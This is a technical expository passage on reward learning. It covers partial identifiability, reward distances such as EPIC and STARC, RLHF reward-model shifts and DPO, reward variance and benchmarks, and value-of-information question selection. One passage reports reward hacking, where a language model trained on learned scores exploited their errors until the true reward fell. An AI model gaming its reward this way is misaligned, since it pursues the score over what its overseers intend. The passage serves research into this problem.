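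The first version also contains the remark that two uses of the same feedback may need different rewards. Suppose an engineer wants the driver's speed in order to design a crash barrier, and each km/h of underestimate adds four units of loss while each km/h of overestimate adds one. A design speed of 90 gives a loss of 40 under either reward, since the driver does 100 under one (4 × 10) and 50 under the other (1 × 40). Designing for 75 would risk a loss of 100. But 75 is the better forecast of the speed, because its error is at most 25, while a forecast of 90 could be off by 40. Any single reward used for both purposes must therefore do worse than necessary on at least one of them.

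This follows from requiring the learner to output a reward function. In the later version, the learner may output whatever the use requires, so it can give the forecaster one number and the engineer another. A learner could also keep the entire feasible set and postpone the choice until someone names the use.

Uninformativeness measures only the loss from ambiguity, not the loss from misspecification. Assuming that a demonstrator is exactly optimal, rather than nearly optimal, leaves fewer feasible rewards and so can lower uninformativeness, but it also raises the risk of misspecification. Lazzati and Metelli accept this tradeoff as long as the stricter assumption still seems realistic.

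### Bounding the gap between two policies

No single algorithm can solve every problem in this framework. Lazzati and Metelli provide an algorithm, Rob-ReL, for estimating how much better policy π1 is than policy π2. It accepts any mixture of three kinds of feedback: demonstrations by someone whose policy is within a stated amount t of the best, comparisons of two trajectories, and comparisons of two policies. For example, a person can compare two policies by watching videos of two drivers and saying who drives better.

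The gap J(π1) − J(π2) is the difference between the two policies' occupancies, multiplied by the reward and summed over steps. Over the feasible set of rewards, the gap ranges from a minimum m to a maximum M. Guessing the midpoint, (M + m)/2, minimizes the worst-case error, which is then (M − m)/2. The algorithm therefore only has to find m and M. Each piece of feedback restricts the reward to a convex region, so any local optimum in the search for m or M is also global.

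Rob-ReL first estimates each policy's occupancies by counting how often the recorded trajectories contain each action in each state. Checking whether a demonstrator comes within t of the best under some candidate reward also requires an estimate of what the best policy would earn, so the algorithm explores the demonstrator's environment to estimate its dynamics. It then searches for M by alternating two steps. One changes the candidate reward to increase the gap, and the other adjusts a penalty for each piece of feedback that the candidate violates. The search for m works the same way, except that it changes the candidate reward to decrease the gap.

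With high probability, the loss of the resulting guess exceeds the uninformativeness by at most ε, and the algorithm's estimate of the uninformativeness is within ε of the true value. The number of trajectories it needs grows polynomially with the size of the problem and with 1/ε², so halving ε takes about four times as many. The proof assumes that some reward satisfies every piece of feedback by a positive margin. No reward can do this if the learner treats demonstrations as exactly optimal, because a demonstrator can at most equal the best policy. The guarantee therefore applies to demonstrations only if the learner allows them to fall somewhat short of optimal.

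The experiment models a three-lane road on which an agent meets balls, squares and triangles. A simulated person, Alice, values these at 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. The learner must estimate how much she prefers a policy of always steering right to one of always steering left, and the true answer is 0.39. It receives one demonstration, two comparisons of policies and three comparisons of trajectories. Rob-ReL finds that the feasible rewards put the answer between m = −0.62 and M = 1.02, so it guesses the midpoint, 0.2, with a worst-case error of 0.82. An estimate from an arbitrary feasible reward could have been wrong by as much as 1.64.

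The actual error is 0.19, but the range from −0.62 to 1.02 includes zero, so the six pieces of feedback do not determine which policy Alice prefers. The guess has the right sign partly by luck. A learner that had to choose one policy would choose to always steer right, with a possible regret of 0.62. Lazzati and Metelli also gave the algorithm the exact policies and dynamics, so the experiment tests the search but not the estimation from data. They ran simulations for the version listed at ICLR 2026, *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning Problems*, to characterise Rob-ReL's performance and illustrate the setting.

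### How far apart two rewards are

The loss in this framework depends on how the learned reward will be used. If the use is still undecided, one can measure how close the learned reward is to the true one and ask what that closeness guarantees. This is possible in benchmarks because their designers know the true reward.

The usual check is to train a policy on the learned reward and see how it behaves. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, object that this takes a lot of computation and can mislead, since training may fail even when the reward is right, and a wrong reward may go unnoticed. Suppose a person prefers outcome A to B and B to C, but the agent learns to prefer A to C and C to B. The agent goes to A, as it should, but if A becomes unavailable after deployment, it goes to C, the person's least preferred outcome.

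Gleave and colleagues propose a distance called EPIC, for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, which requires no training. The first step removes potential shaping by replacing each reward with

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

Here S and S′ are states and A is an action, all drawn at random from fixed distributions that don't depend on the environment's dynamics. If shaping raises Φ(s) by 1, it lowers both the reward of a step out of s and the average reward of steps out of s by 1, so the change cancels when the formula subtracts that average. The other two terms cancel the effect of shaping on the state that the agent enters and any constant added to all rewards. The method then computes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen set of steps, and the distance is √((1 − ρ)/2). It runs from 0, for rewards that differ only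 by shaping and scaling, to 1 for opposite rewards.

EPIC ignores how the environment works, which is helpful if the environment may change. But it also counts differences that don't matter in the environment at hand, such as redistribution over successor states. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, define a family of distances tied to a particular environment. STARC stands for Standardised Reward Comparison, and a STARC distance takes three steps:

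1. Remove shaping and redistribution. One way is to fix any policy π and replace the reward of each step with the expected value of R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′), where V is the expected return from a state under π. The result is how much better it is to take action a once and then follow π than to follow π from the start.
2. Divide the result by its size, so that scaling drops out.
3. Measure the distance between the two standardised rewards.

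In the earlier example, the true rewards for three actions are 10, 6 and 1, and the learned rewards are 3, −50 and 2. If π chooses at random, the first step subtracts each reward's average. Dividing by Euclidean length then gives (0.68, 0.05, −0.73) for the true reward and (0.42, −0.82, 0.40) for the learned one. The distance between them is 1.45, out of a possible 2, even though the first action is best under both.

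The reason is that a STARC distance is zero only when two rewards rank all policies the same way, and its regret bound covers any pair of policies. Let R1 be the true reward and R2 the learned one. If π2 is at least as good as π1 according to R2, then changing from π1 to π2 loses at most

J1(π1) − J1(π2) ≤ U · (max J1 − min J1) · d(R1, R2)

The bracket is the gap between the best and worst possible returns under the true reward, and U is a constant that depends on the environment and the chosen distance. The bound holds because returns are linear in occupancy. Let δ be the occupancies of π1 minus those of π2, and let s1 and s2 be the standardised rewards. Since π1 does no better than π2 under R2, δ · s2 is at most zero. So δ · s1 is at most δ · (s1 − s2), which is small when s1 and s2 are close.

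In the example, suppose a policy takes the first action 98 per cent of the time and the second 2 per cent. Its true return is 9.92, but the learned reward gives it only 1.94 because of the −50. Always taking the third action scores 2 under the learned reward, so an optimiser comparing the two policies would switch to it. The switch would lose 8.92 of true return out of a possible 9, though only imperfect training would lead to it.

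Skalse and colleagues also prove a lower bound. For any two rewards, some pair of policies fits the description above and loses at least a fixed multiple of the distance between the rewards, again relative to the range of returns. A small STARC distance is therefore both sufficient and necessary for low worst-case regret, and any other distance with both properties must agree with STARC up to constant factors. They acknowledge that their definition of regret is fairly strong and that a weaker one might allow more permissive distances. For a learner that needs only the best plan, a small STARC distance requires identifying more than the decision-relevant part of the reward.

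EPIC's bound compares only the optimal policies for the two rewards, but it also covers environments that nobody has seen yet:

regret ≤ 16 · K · ‖R‖ · D_EPIC / (1 − γ)

‖R‖ is the size of the true reward, and K measures how badly the steps used to compute the distance cover the steps that the two optimal policies take. Skalse and colleagues object to the factor ‖R‖ because a reward can contain large numbers even when all policies earn nearly the same return. The bound then allows a regret as large as the whole range of returns. EPIC also gives no lower bound on regret. Gleave and colleagues point out that no distance could give one in every environment, because regret is always zero when actions have no effect.

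In tests on small random environments, with 49,152 pairs of rewards, EPIC had a correlation of 0.78 with regret and a comparable STARC distance had 0.86, with regret computed from optimal policies alone. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) notes that exact EPIC requires the reward of every transition, which is feasible only in small environments. Some STARC distances need only sampled steps, but sampling adds error. In a simulated robot-arm task, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of 0.90 between a reward and a shaped copy of itself, although the true distance was 0. The estimates still put four altered rewards in the expected order, so they could help someone choose between reward models, but they could not certify that a reward was close enough to be safe.

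### Why low error on the training data is not enough

A more common measure is the learned reward's average error on a set of data. Skalse and colleagues note that this measures accuracy only in the kinds of situations found in the data, and that optimising the reward takes the agent into other situations. Fluri, Lang and colleagues warn in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2024) that low training error does not guarantee low regret.

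For example, suppose an agent chooses one of 1,000 routes, each worth between 0 and 1, and the data cover them all equally. The learned reward is exact for 999 routes, including one worth 1, but it values the last route at 2 when that route is worth 0. The average error is only 2/1,000 = 0.002. But the agent chooses the route with the highest learned reward, so it takes the overvalued one, and its regret is 1, the largest possible. If that route appeared only once in a million samples, the average error would be 0.000002 and the regret would still be 1.

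A low average error guarantees low regret if it is low enough for the data's coverage. If every route makes up at least a share p of the data and the average error is ε, the errors on the best route and the chosen route add up to at most ε/p, so the regret is also at most ε/p. With 1,000 routes covered equally, guaranteeing a regret below 0.1 requires an average error below 0.0001. The constant K in EPIC's bound plays a similar role to 1/p. Gleave and colleagues show that, for data spread evenly over all conceivable steps, K can be as large as the number of states squared times the number of actions. That is about 4,000 for a toy environment with 32 states and 4 actions, and it grows quickly in larger environments.

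Partial identifiability is the extreme case, where p is zero for some steps. The data then place no limit on the error at those steps, but this does no harm if neither the learned policy nor the best policy takes them.

### When the worst case is too cautious

A single far-fetched reward can determine the worst-case answer. Suppose a third reward also fits the late driver's behaviour, but predicts 200 km/h on days when they are not late. The robust prediction rises from 75 to 125 km/h, even if nobody finds that reward plausible. Lazzati and Metelli use the worst case because they assume the learner has no probabilities for the rewards in the feasible set. A learner that has these probabilities can minimise the average loss instead, which is how they interpret the Bayesian approach that Ramachandran and Amir introduced in 2007.

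For the two original rewards, if 95 per cent of drivers who speed when late keep to the limit otherwise, a prediction of 50 km/h has an average error of 0.05 × 50 = 2.5 km/h. The robust prediction of 75 km/h is off by 25 km/h every time. Someone forecasting the speeds of thousands of drivers should clearly predict 50 km/h, but someone deciding once whether a child can safely cross the road might not.

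The probabilities are hard to justify. When the feasible rewards all fit the feedback equally well, no amount of it can change their relative probabilities, so these must come from the learner's prior beliefs. Even if the learner treats all feasible rewards as equally likely, the result depends on how the rewards are divided. If the law-abiding driver's reward is split into two, one for fear of fines and one for fear of crashes, the probability of 100 km/h falls from a half to a third, while the worst-case prediction stays at 75 km/h.

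Intermediate rules are also possible. Lazzati and Metelli cite work by Brown and colleagues that replaces the average with a risk measure, such as the average loss over the worst few per cent of cases. With the 95 per cent figure above, a learner that considered only the worst twentieth of cases would predict 75, while one that considered the worst half would predict 50. The fraction determines how much weight an unlikely reward gets, but the learner still needs the probabilities unless the uninformativeness is already low enough to accept.

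## What language-model training needs from a reward model

Developers of language models can use a learned reward to pick the best of several answers, to train the language model, or to filter data, and these uses tolerate different amounts of ambiguity in the reward. In RLHF the reward function is usually a reward model, a neural network that takes a prompt x and an answer y and outputs a score r(x, y). People compare two answers to the same prompt, and the developers fit the scores to these comparisons with the Bradley–Terry model.

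### One unknown number for each prompt

Suppose one prompt asks for a summary of an email and another asks for a proof. The true scores are 3 and 1 for summaries A and B, and 1 and 0 for proofs C and D. A reward model scores both summaries correctly but scores each proof 5 too high, at 6 and 5. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people prefer A to B 88 per cent of the time and C to D 73 per cent of the time. The faulty reward model predicts the same rates, because 6 − 5 equals 1 − 0.

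Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + f(x)

Comparisons between answers to the same prompt cannot distinguish equivalent rewards, however many are collected. In the terms of the earlier ordering, each prompt is a separate starting state, and f(x) is potential shaping with a different potential at each start. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) explains that only one constant would remain undetermined if people also compared answers to different prompts. With only same-prompt comparisons, one constant per prompt remains undetermined, or 100,000 constants for 100,000 prompts.

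A neural network can't set the constant for each prompt independently, because it uses the same parameters for every prompt. But *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep-learning theory, points out that the training data supervise only differences between scores. The loss therefore doesn't push a prompt's constant towards its true value.

### Why the shift leaves the best policy unchanged

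The reinforcement learning step in RLHF starts from a reference model, which is the language model as it stands before this step. Training maximises the expected score minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model:

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The KL divergence measures how much the trained model's probabilities differ from the reference model's, and β sets how heavily the objective penalizes that difference. (This β is different from the earlier one, which described how error-prone a person is.) Adding f(x) to every score for a prompt x changes the objective by the same amount for every policy, because the policy does not affect which prompts appear. The best policy therefore stays the same.

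The formula for that policy shows the same thing:

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of the numerators over all possible answers, so that the probabilities add up to 1. A shift multiplies every numerator, and therefore Z(x), by exp(f(x)/β), so the factor cancels. Suppose β is 1 and the reference model writes proof C 10 per cent of the time and proof D 90 per cent. With the true scores of 1 and 0, C's new probability is 0.1e / (0.1e + 0.9), or 23 per cent. With scores of 6 and 5, it is 0.1e⁶ / (0.1e⁶ + 0.9e⁵), which is also 23 per cent.

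Rafailov and colleagues built a training method on this cancellation. Solving the formula for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry model subtracts one answer's reward from another's. The difference contains only the two language models' probabilities. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) therefore adjusts the language model until these probabilities fit people's comparisons, without training a separate reward model or running reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, every equivalence class contains a reward of the required form, so restricting rewards to that form excludes no class. Any member of the right class is enough, and DPO selects the one for which Z(x) is 1.

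The shift also leaves the best policy in ordinary reinforcement learning unchanged, but it can make that policy harder to reach. Suppose the model currently gives summaries A and B with equal probability, and a simple training method estimates from one sampled answer how far to raise A's logit, the number behind its probability. With scores of 3 for A and 1 for B, the estimate is +1.5 if the model writes A and −0.5 if it writes B, which averages 0.5. If both scores were 100 higher, the estimates would be +51.5 and −50.5. The average would still be 0.5, but each single estimate would be far from it. Rafailov and colleagues warn that this noise can destabilize training. Developers reduce it by subtracting a baseline from each score, such as the average score of other answers to the same prompt.

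### Scores that have to compare different prompts

The shift does matter when a developer compares scores from different prompts. The table also lists the scores that DPO's reward would give if the reference model wrote summary A 20 per cent of the time and summary B 80 per cent.

| Answer | True score | Score with a shift of 5 on proofs | Score implied by DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary A | 3 | 3 | 1.18 |
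| Summary B | 1 | 1 | −0.82 |
| Proof C | 1 | 6 | 0.84 |
| Proof D | 0 | 5 | −0.16 |

Within each prompt, the scores differ by the same amounts in all three columns, so all three lead to the same trained model. But a developer who used the middle column to keep the higher-scoring half of the data would keep both proofs and discard summary A, the best of the four answers. The DPO column ranks proof D above summary B, although B is better, because DPO scores an answer relative to how well the reference model already does on that prompt. The reference model usually does worse on the proof, so DPO compares a poor proof with a lower baseline.

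Filtering of this kind is common, and *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) lists it among the main uses of reward models. *Atla Selene Mini* (2025), which describes an evaluation model, compares training on samples selected by a reward model with training on the same number of random samples, for instance 20,000 each. Selection helped a great deal with some datasets and less with others. Unequal shifts between prompts would produce this pattern, but so would differences in how much bad data each dataset contained, and the comparison doesn't distinguish the two.

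A safety filter that blocks every answer below a fixed score has the same problem. With a threshold of 2, the shifted scores let through proof D, whose true score is 0. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends an extra calibration step that turns scores into probabilities before using them for safety filtering or for routing requests between models. But a calibration that uses only the score can't undo a shift that varies by prompt, because it treats a 5 for a proof the same as a 5 for a summary. It also needs information about the prompt, such as answers whose quality people have judged on an absolute scale.

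Another remedy is to ask people to compare answers to different prompts. If they preferred summary A to proof C 88 times in 100, A's score would be 2 higher than C's. That would rule out the shifted scores, which predict a rate of only 5 in 100. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that mixing prompts is better than restricting comparisons to a single prompt. Their argument is about how well the reward model learns, so it would apply even to a developer who never compares scores across prompts. However, it is less clear what people mean when they prefer a summary of one thing to a proof of another.

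### What picking and training each require

In best-of-N sampling, the language model writes N answers to a prompt and the user receives the one the reward model scores highest. Because the answers already exist, the choice involves no gamble and depends only on how the reward ranks them. Sun and colleagues note that any transformation of the reward that preserves this ranking selects the same answer, even if the transformation differs from prompt to prompt.

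Reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart the scores are. In the earlier example of the two summaries, β is 1 and the reference model writes A 20 per cent of the time.

| Scores for A and B | Best-of-N picks | Share of A under the best policy |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 1 | A | 65% |
| 6 and 2 | A | 93% |
| 1.1 and 1 | A | 22% |

A developer can undo the doubling in the second row by also doubling β, but no single β can correct a reward model that widens the gaps on some prompts and narrows them on others.

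Small gaps also slow training down. Policy-gradient methods, the standard kind of reinforcement learning for language models, raise the probability of an answer in proportion to how far its score exceeds the model's current average. If all the answers the model is likely to write have nearly the same score, each update barely changes the model. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure this with the reward variance, the variance of the scores over the answers that the language model currently gives to a prompt. They prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount is at least proportional to the average reward variance to the power −1/3. Shrinking every gap from 2 to 0.1 divides the variance by 400, which makes this minimum time about seven times as long.

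The per-prompt shift doesn't affect the variance of a prompt's rewards, so developers can compare prompts by reward variance even where the scores themselves are not comparable. *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (2026) describes methods that do this, for example by sampling training prompts in proportion to their variance.

Razin and colleagues also prove that a reward model that ranks every pair of answers correctly can take arbitrarily long to train a language model, while one that ranks almost every pair wrongly can train it quickly. The inaccurate model scores one good answer high and all the rest much lower. With 1,000 possible answers, it might rank correctly only the pairs that include the good one, which are 0.2 per cent of all pairs. Those are the pairs that matter for a policy that only has to learn to give a good answer. Training is quick only if the language model already gives that answer reasonably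 often, and the proof assumes a simplified policy that stores a separate number for each answer.

### A perfect ranking that trained slowly

Razin and colleagues tested this on the language model Pythia-2.8B. They needed a true reward that they could compute, so they used the scores of an existing reward model, ArmoRM, in place of people's preferences. They trained five reward models on comparisons labelled by ArmoRM, varying the share that came from Pythia's own answers. They made a sixth by squeezing the true reward's scores closer together without changing their order. They normalised all six in the same way so that no model had an advantage merely because its scores were larger.

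| Reward | Variance on Pythia's answers | Accuracy on Pythia's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Trained only on Pythia's own answers | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Trained on none of Pythia's answers | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| True reward, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% |

Training on the squeezed reward raised the true reward much more slowly than training on the less accurate models did. After one pass through the prompts, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with the variance, −0.28 with accuracy on Pythia's answers, and 0.94 with a combination of variance and accuracy.

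These figures come from only six reward models, one of which the researchers built to be accurate and slow, and they acknowledge that the relationship with accuracy depends on which models are included. It is more telling that training on one of the learned rewards worked better over the first couple of passes than training on the true reward. Someone who trains on the true reward has full information about it, so the slow start must come from the optimisation. With longer training, the gains from the learned rewards levelled off sooner, and the true reward sometimes began to fall because the language model was exploiting errors in the learned scores, which is known as reward hacking.

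Multiplying all the scores by a constant would raise the variance but also amplify the noise in the updates. In preliminary tests, Razin and colleagues found that this scaling didn't change the pattern.

The variance also depends on which language model is being trained. A second experiment used four public reward models to train several versions of Pythia and Llama, and the best reward model differed between language models. The reward model with the highest variance on every language model produced the largest rise in its own score, but it was too inaccurate for the true reward to rise as well.

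### How far benchmarks predict results

Most reward-model benchmarks measure accuracy within a prompt, which is close to what best-of-N requires, but they do not measure the shift. RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts, and for most of them the reward model must pick the one correct answer out of four. Prompts in the Ties group each have several correct answers, such as a request to name a colour of the rainbow. For these, the benchmark also checks whether the reward gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the gaps among the correct ones.

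Malik and colleagues had the language model Tulu 3 8B SFT write 16 answers to each prompt from seven standard tests, and used each of 113 reward models to select the answer it scored highest. The reward models' benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the selected answers. But the reward models varied widely in quality, so the correlation doesn't show that the benchmark can tell the best few apart.

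They then used 17 reward models to train the same language model with PPO, a policy-gradient algorithm. The model's average score on nine tests was 54.1 before training. Reward models with benchmark scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 raised it to about the same level, close to the 60.3 that DPO reached with the same preference data. Results dropped sharply when the reward model started from a different base model than the language model did, or learned from a different mix of prompts. Some of the reward models with the highest benchmark scores didn't improve the language model at all.

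The levelling-off fits the idea that much of a reward model's accuracy is irrelevant to training. But PPO, with its KL penalty, may have changed the language model too little for the extra accuracy to show. Malik and colleagues also report the best checkpoint from several training settings, which could hide a collapse later in training.

Several other projects found that a high benchmark score doesn't guarantee good training. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among the top reward models, scores on the first RewardBench had become negatively correlated with results after RLHF. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), reward models with higher RewardBench scores did not always produce better results on ArenaHard, a test of open-ended answers. A 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to push the language model towards longer answers, while answer lengths stayed much more stable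 with a 72-billion-parameter one. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) claims that its benchmark, which tests whether a reward model can follow individual users' preferences, predicts best-of-N and PPO results significantly better than other benchmarks do.

### Counting only the errors that matter

A benchmark might predict training better if it ignored errors that have little effect on training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) identifies such errors. If an answer scores below the language model's current average, training generally lowers its probability, so it matters little whether the score is slightly too low or far too low. An error on an answer that the model almost never gives also has little effect, though the guarantee that the effect is small weakens exponentially as training continues.

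Some reward errors even help training. In one of their simulations, the best answer is worth 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1, and the policy starts out more likely to give the mediocre answer than the best. Trained on these true values, the policy moves almost entirely to the mediocre answer and stays there for a long time. If the reward wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1, the policy moves directly to the best one. Something similar happened when they trained Qwen3-1.7B to follow two instructions at once. When one instruction was much easier than the other, giving half credit for each sometimes taught the model only the easier one, while rewarding it only for following both could teach both. In other cases, partial credit worked better.

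The wrong score for the mediocre answer would be a serious error under distances such as STARC, which measure whether two rewards rank all policies alike. Shang and colleagues point out that an error can change this ranking without doing harm, and can slow training even if it preserves the ranking.

They used part of this analysis to define a new accuracy measure, which doesn't count a wrong ranking as an error if every answer that should have lost still scores below the language model's average. They then trained four language models with 13 reward models each, again with ArmoRM as the true reward. The new measure usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with that gain stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Giving more weight to answers that the language model was likely to write didn't consistently help.

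That is a weak result for the most direct attempt to grade a reward model only on what its use requires. The measure may have left out errors that matter, because it is based on the language model before training and can miss answers that become common later. It also wasn't designed to capture how fast a reward model trains the language model, which depends on the variance.

### Missing knowledge or slow optimisation

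When a language model trains poorly on a reward model, the reward model may be scoring relevant answers incorrectly, or it may be scoring them correctly but providing too little signal for training. Best-of-N mostly avoids this ambiguity because it involves no training and scores only answers from a fixed language model. Reinforcement learning changes which answers the language model gives, so the relevant part of the reward grows during training to include answers that were rare at the start.

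The reward model's score helps to tell the two problems apart. *R-Align* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B separately with two reward models that had similar accuracy on three benchmarks. The score rose steadily in both runs, but one trained model kept improving on tests of general ability, science, code and instruction following, while the other collapsed. The optimisation was working in both runs, so the reward model that led to the collapse must have been wrong about the answers that training produced. If the score hardly moves, the problem is more likely to be low variance.

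The failures of Malik and colleagues' mismatched reward models are harder to diagnose. The benchmark still predicted how well these models would pick among the language model's initial answers, but training the language model on their rewards often failed. The reward models might have misjudged answers that appeared only during training, or they might have given the initial answers rewards that were too similar. Changing a reward model's base model can change both its errors and the variance of its rewards. Training the same language model on a known true reward, as Razin and colleagues did, controls for the difficulty of the optimisation but requires a simulated person in place of a real one.

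## Choosing questions by whether the answer could change the plan

A learner that chooses its own questions can skip those whose answers would not change what it does. Researchers call each question a query, and they want to ask as few as possible because people's time costs far more than simulated practice.

### What an answer is worth

The idea comes from decision analysis, the study of how to make important choices under uncertainty. Ronald Howard, an engineer at Stanford, set it out in 1966 in a paper called *Information Value Theory*, which Howard and Matheson (1984) reprinted in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*. Howard objected that Claude Shannon's theory of information considers only probabilities. If losing everything on the stock market and having whale steak for supper are equally likely, news of either one carries the same amount of information.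 Howard proposed measuring information by how much it should improve a decision:

V(q) = E[best expected return after the answer to q] − best expected return now

The average is over all the answers the decision maker thinks possible. V(q) is zero if the same plan remains best after each of them.

In Howard's example, a company bids for a contract without knowing its own costs or the lowest rival bid. With the amounts scaled for convenience, the cost is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $96,000, and the lowest rival bid anything from $0 to $192,000. The best bid is $120,000. It wins 37.5 per cent of the time and exceeds the average cost by $72,000, so the expected profit is $27,000.

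| What the company learns | Expected profit | Value of the information |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $27,000 | |
| Its own cost | $28,000 | $1,000 |
| The lowest rival bid | $54,000 | $27,000 |
| Both | $56,000 | $29,000 |

The range for the rival bid is only twice as wide as the range for the cost, but knowing the rival bid is worth 27 times as much. A company that knows the rival bid can bid the highest price that still wins, or stay out if that price is too low. A company that knows only its own cost sets its bid between $96,000 and $144,000 and still can't tell whether it will win. Howard concluded that the company should not hire cost accountants unless they charge much less than $1,000.

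The same calculation works for the food robot. Suppose that, under the robot's prior, each food's rating is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, independently of the others. Plans A and B then look equally good, since the apple and the corn are each worth 5 on average.

| Question | Value of the answer |
|---|---|
| What is the cherry's rating? | 0 |
| What is the pear's rating? | 0 |
| What is the apple's rating? | 1.25 |
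| Is the apple worth more than 5? | 1.25 |
| Is the apple worth more than 8? | 0.8 |
| What are the apple's and the corn's ratings? | 1.67 |
| Is the corn better than the apple? | 1.67 |

A learner that chose questions to reduce its uncertainty about the reward everywhere would have no reason to ask about the apple rather than the pear, because its uncertainty about both is the same. It would also ask for an exact rating rather than a yes or no, although "Is the apple worth more than 5?" is just as useful for choosing a plan. The comparison in the last row is as useful as two exact ratings.

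The value of a question changes as answers come in. If the person rates the apple at 3, the robot will favour the corn, and asking for the corn's rating is now worth only 0.45. *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (a POMDP is a decision process whose state the decision maker cannot fully observe) concludes that even relevant information may hardly improve a decision, and that a system can safely ignore it when the improvement doesn't justify the effort of obtaining it.

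### Asking patients about prenatal tests

*Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) uses the value of information to choose questions about a person's utility function, which assigns a number to each possible outcome. The program it describes advises pregnant women on whether to have a test for chromosomal abnormalities such as Down's syndrome. Two tests are available, and both carry a risk of miscarriage. In the model, one test is riskier but more accurate, and doctors can perform it earlier.

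The best choice about prenatal testing depends heavily on how a woman feels about a miscarriage and about having a child with Down's syndrome. Clinicians often used the same utility function for everyone, which led them to recommend testing to all women over 35. Asking each woman for her full utility function was impractical, because the model has 108 outcomes and the standard method takes several questions for each.

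The program treats the woman's utilities as uncertain and begins with a probability distribution that it estimates from earlier patients. It then repeats these steps:

1. Find the best strategy for the average utilities under the current distribution.
2. Estimate the expected loss from recommending that strategy now. To do this, draw possible utility functions from the distribution and compare the strategy with the best one for each.
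3. If the expected loss is below a threshold, stop and make the recommendation.
4. Otherwise, ask the question with the highest value and update the distribution with the answer.

Each question is a choice between a certain outcome and a gamble on the best and worst outcomes, as before, with s as the probability of the best. On a scale from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best, a woman who prefers the certain outcome values it above s. Chajewska and colleagues prove that the program has to consider only a few of the infinitely many possible values of s. If the utilities are independent and only one of them varies, each strategy's expected utility is a straight line when plotted against that utility. The most useful s to ask about is always where two of these lines cross, because the recommendation would switch there. For the food robot, plan A's value rises with the apple's rating while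 plan B's stays the same. The lines cross at 5, so 5 is a better threshold to ask about than 8.

Chajewska and colleagues tested the program on the utility functions of 51 women from an earlier study. With the looser of two stopping thresholds, it asked between 2.3 and 3.9 questions on average, depending on the woman's age, and the average loss was between 0.01 and 0.04. The stricter threshold required 5.9 to 9.0 questions and reduced the average loss to between 0.001 and 0.015. Some losses were much larger than average, including one of 0.28 with the looser threshold.

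The questions were also fairly easy to answer. In the first question, s was on average 0.41 away from the point where the woman would have been indifferent between the two options. People answer most reliably when they are far from that point. But the test took its answers from utilities the women had already stated, so it did not show how consistently they would have answered the program's own questions. Chajewska and colleagues note that different elicitation methods give very different results for the same person.

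The program calculates the value of each question as though it were the last, because considering every possible sequence of questions is intractable. This can make a learner stop too soon. Suppose the food robot's estimates range from 0 to 6 for the apple and from 4 to 10 for the corn. Learning the value of only one food couldn't change its choice of corn, because the apple's maximum of 6 is below the corn's average of 7, and the corn's minimum of 4 is above the apple's average of 3. Each question therefore has no value alone, but the two answers together could show that the apple is better.

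The value of a question also depends on the learner's beliefs. If the robot were certain that the apple was worth less than 4 and the corn more than 5, it would see no value in asking about either, even if those beliefs were wrong.

In *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion*, Wang and Boutilier choose questions without needing probabilities, aiming to reduce the largest possible regret with as few questions as possible. If the food robot has to commit to one plan, its regret could be as high as 10. Asking whether the apple is worth more than 5 reduces this to 5, whatever the answer. If the answer is yes, for example, the robot chooses plan A, and the worst case is an apple worth barely more than 5 and corn worth 10. Asking about the pear leaves the largest possible regret at 10.

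### Finding the pair of plans that most needs a question

A reinforcement learner usually has far too many policies to calculate the value of every question exactly. Lindner and colleagues instead use information gain, the expected fall in uncertainty about some quantity once the answer is known. Earlier methods measured information gain about the reward function itself, but their method, Information Directed Reward Learning (IDRL), measures it about the difference in return between two policies that might be best.

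The learner keeps a probability distribution over reward functions and proceeds as follows:

1. Draw several reward functions from the distribution and find an approximately optimal policy for each. These are the candidate policies.
2. Choose the two candidates, π1 and π2, whose difference in return is most uncertain. Uncertainty here means entropy, written H:

   (π1, π2) = argmax over candidate pairs of H(J(π) − J(π′))

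3. Choose the query whose answer would give the most information, written I, about that difference:

   q* = argmax over queries of I(J(π1) − J(π2); answer to q)

4. Ask the person, update the distribution and go back to the start.

When the questions run out, the learner trains a policy on the average reward under its final distribution.

If the learner's beliefs are Gaussian (bell-shaped), it can use variances for steps 2 and 3. It chooses the pair whose difference has the largest variance, and then the query that would leave the smallest variance. For the food robot, suppose the ratings are independent and each has a variance of 9. The difference between plans A and B is the apple's rating minus the corn's, so its variance is 18. Learning the exact rating of the apple or the corn would halve this to 9, and learning both would reduce it to 0. Learning the rating of the cherry or the pear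 would leave it unchanged.

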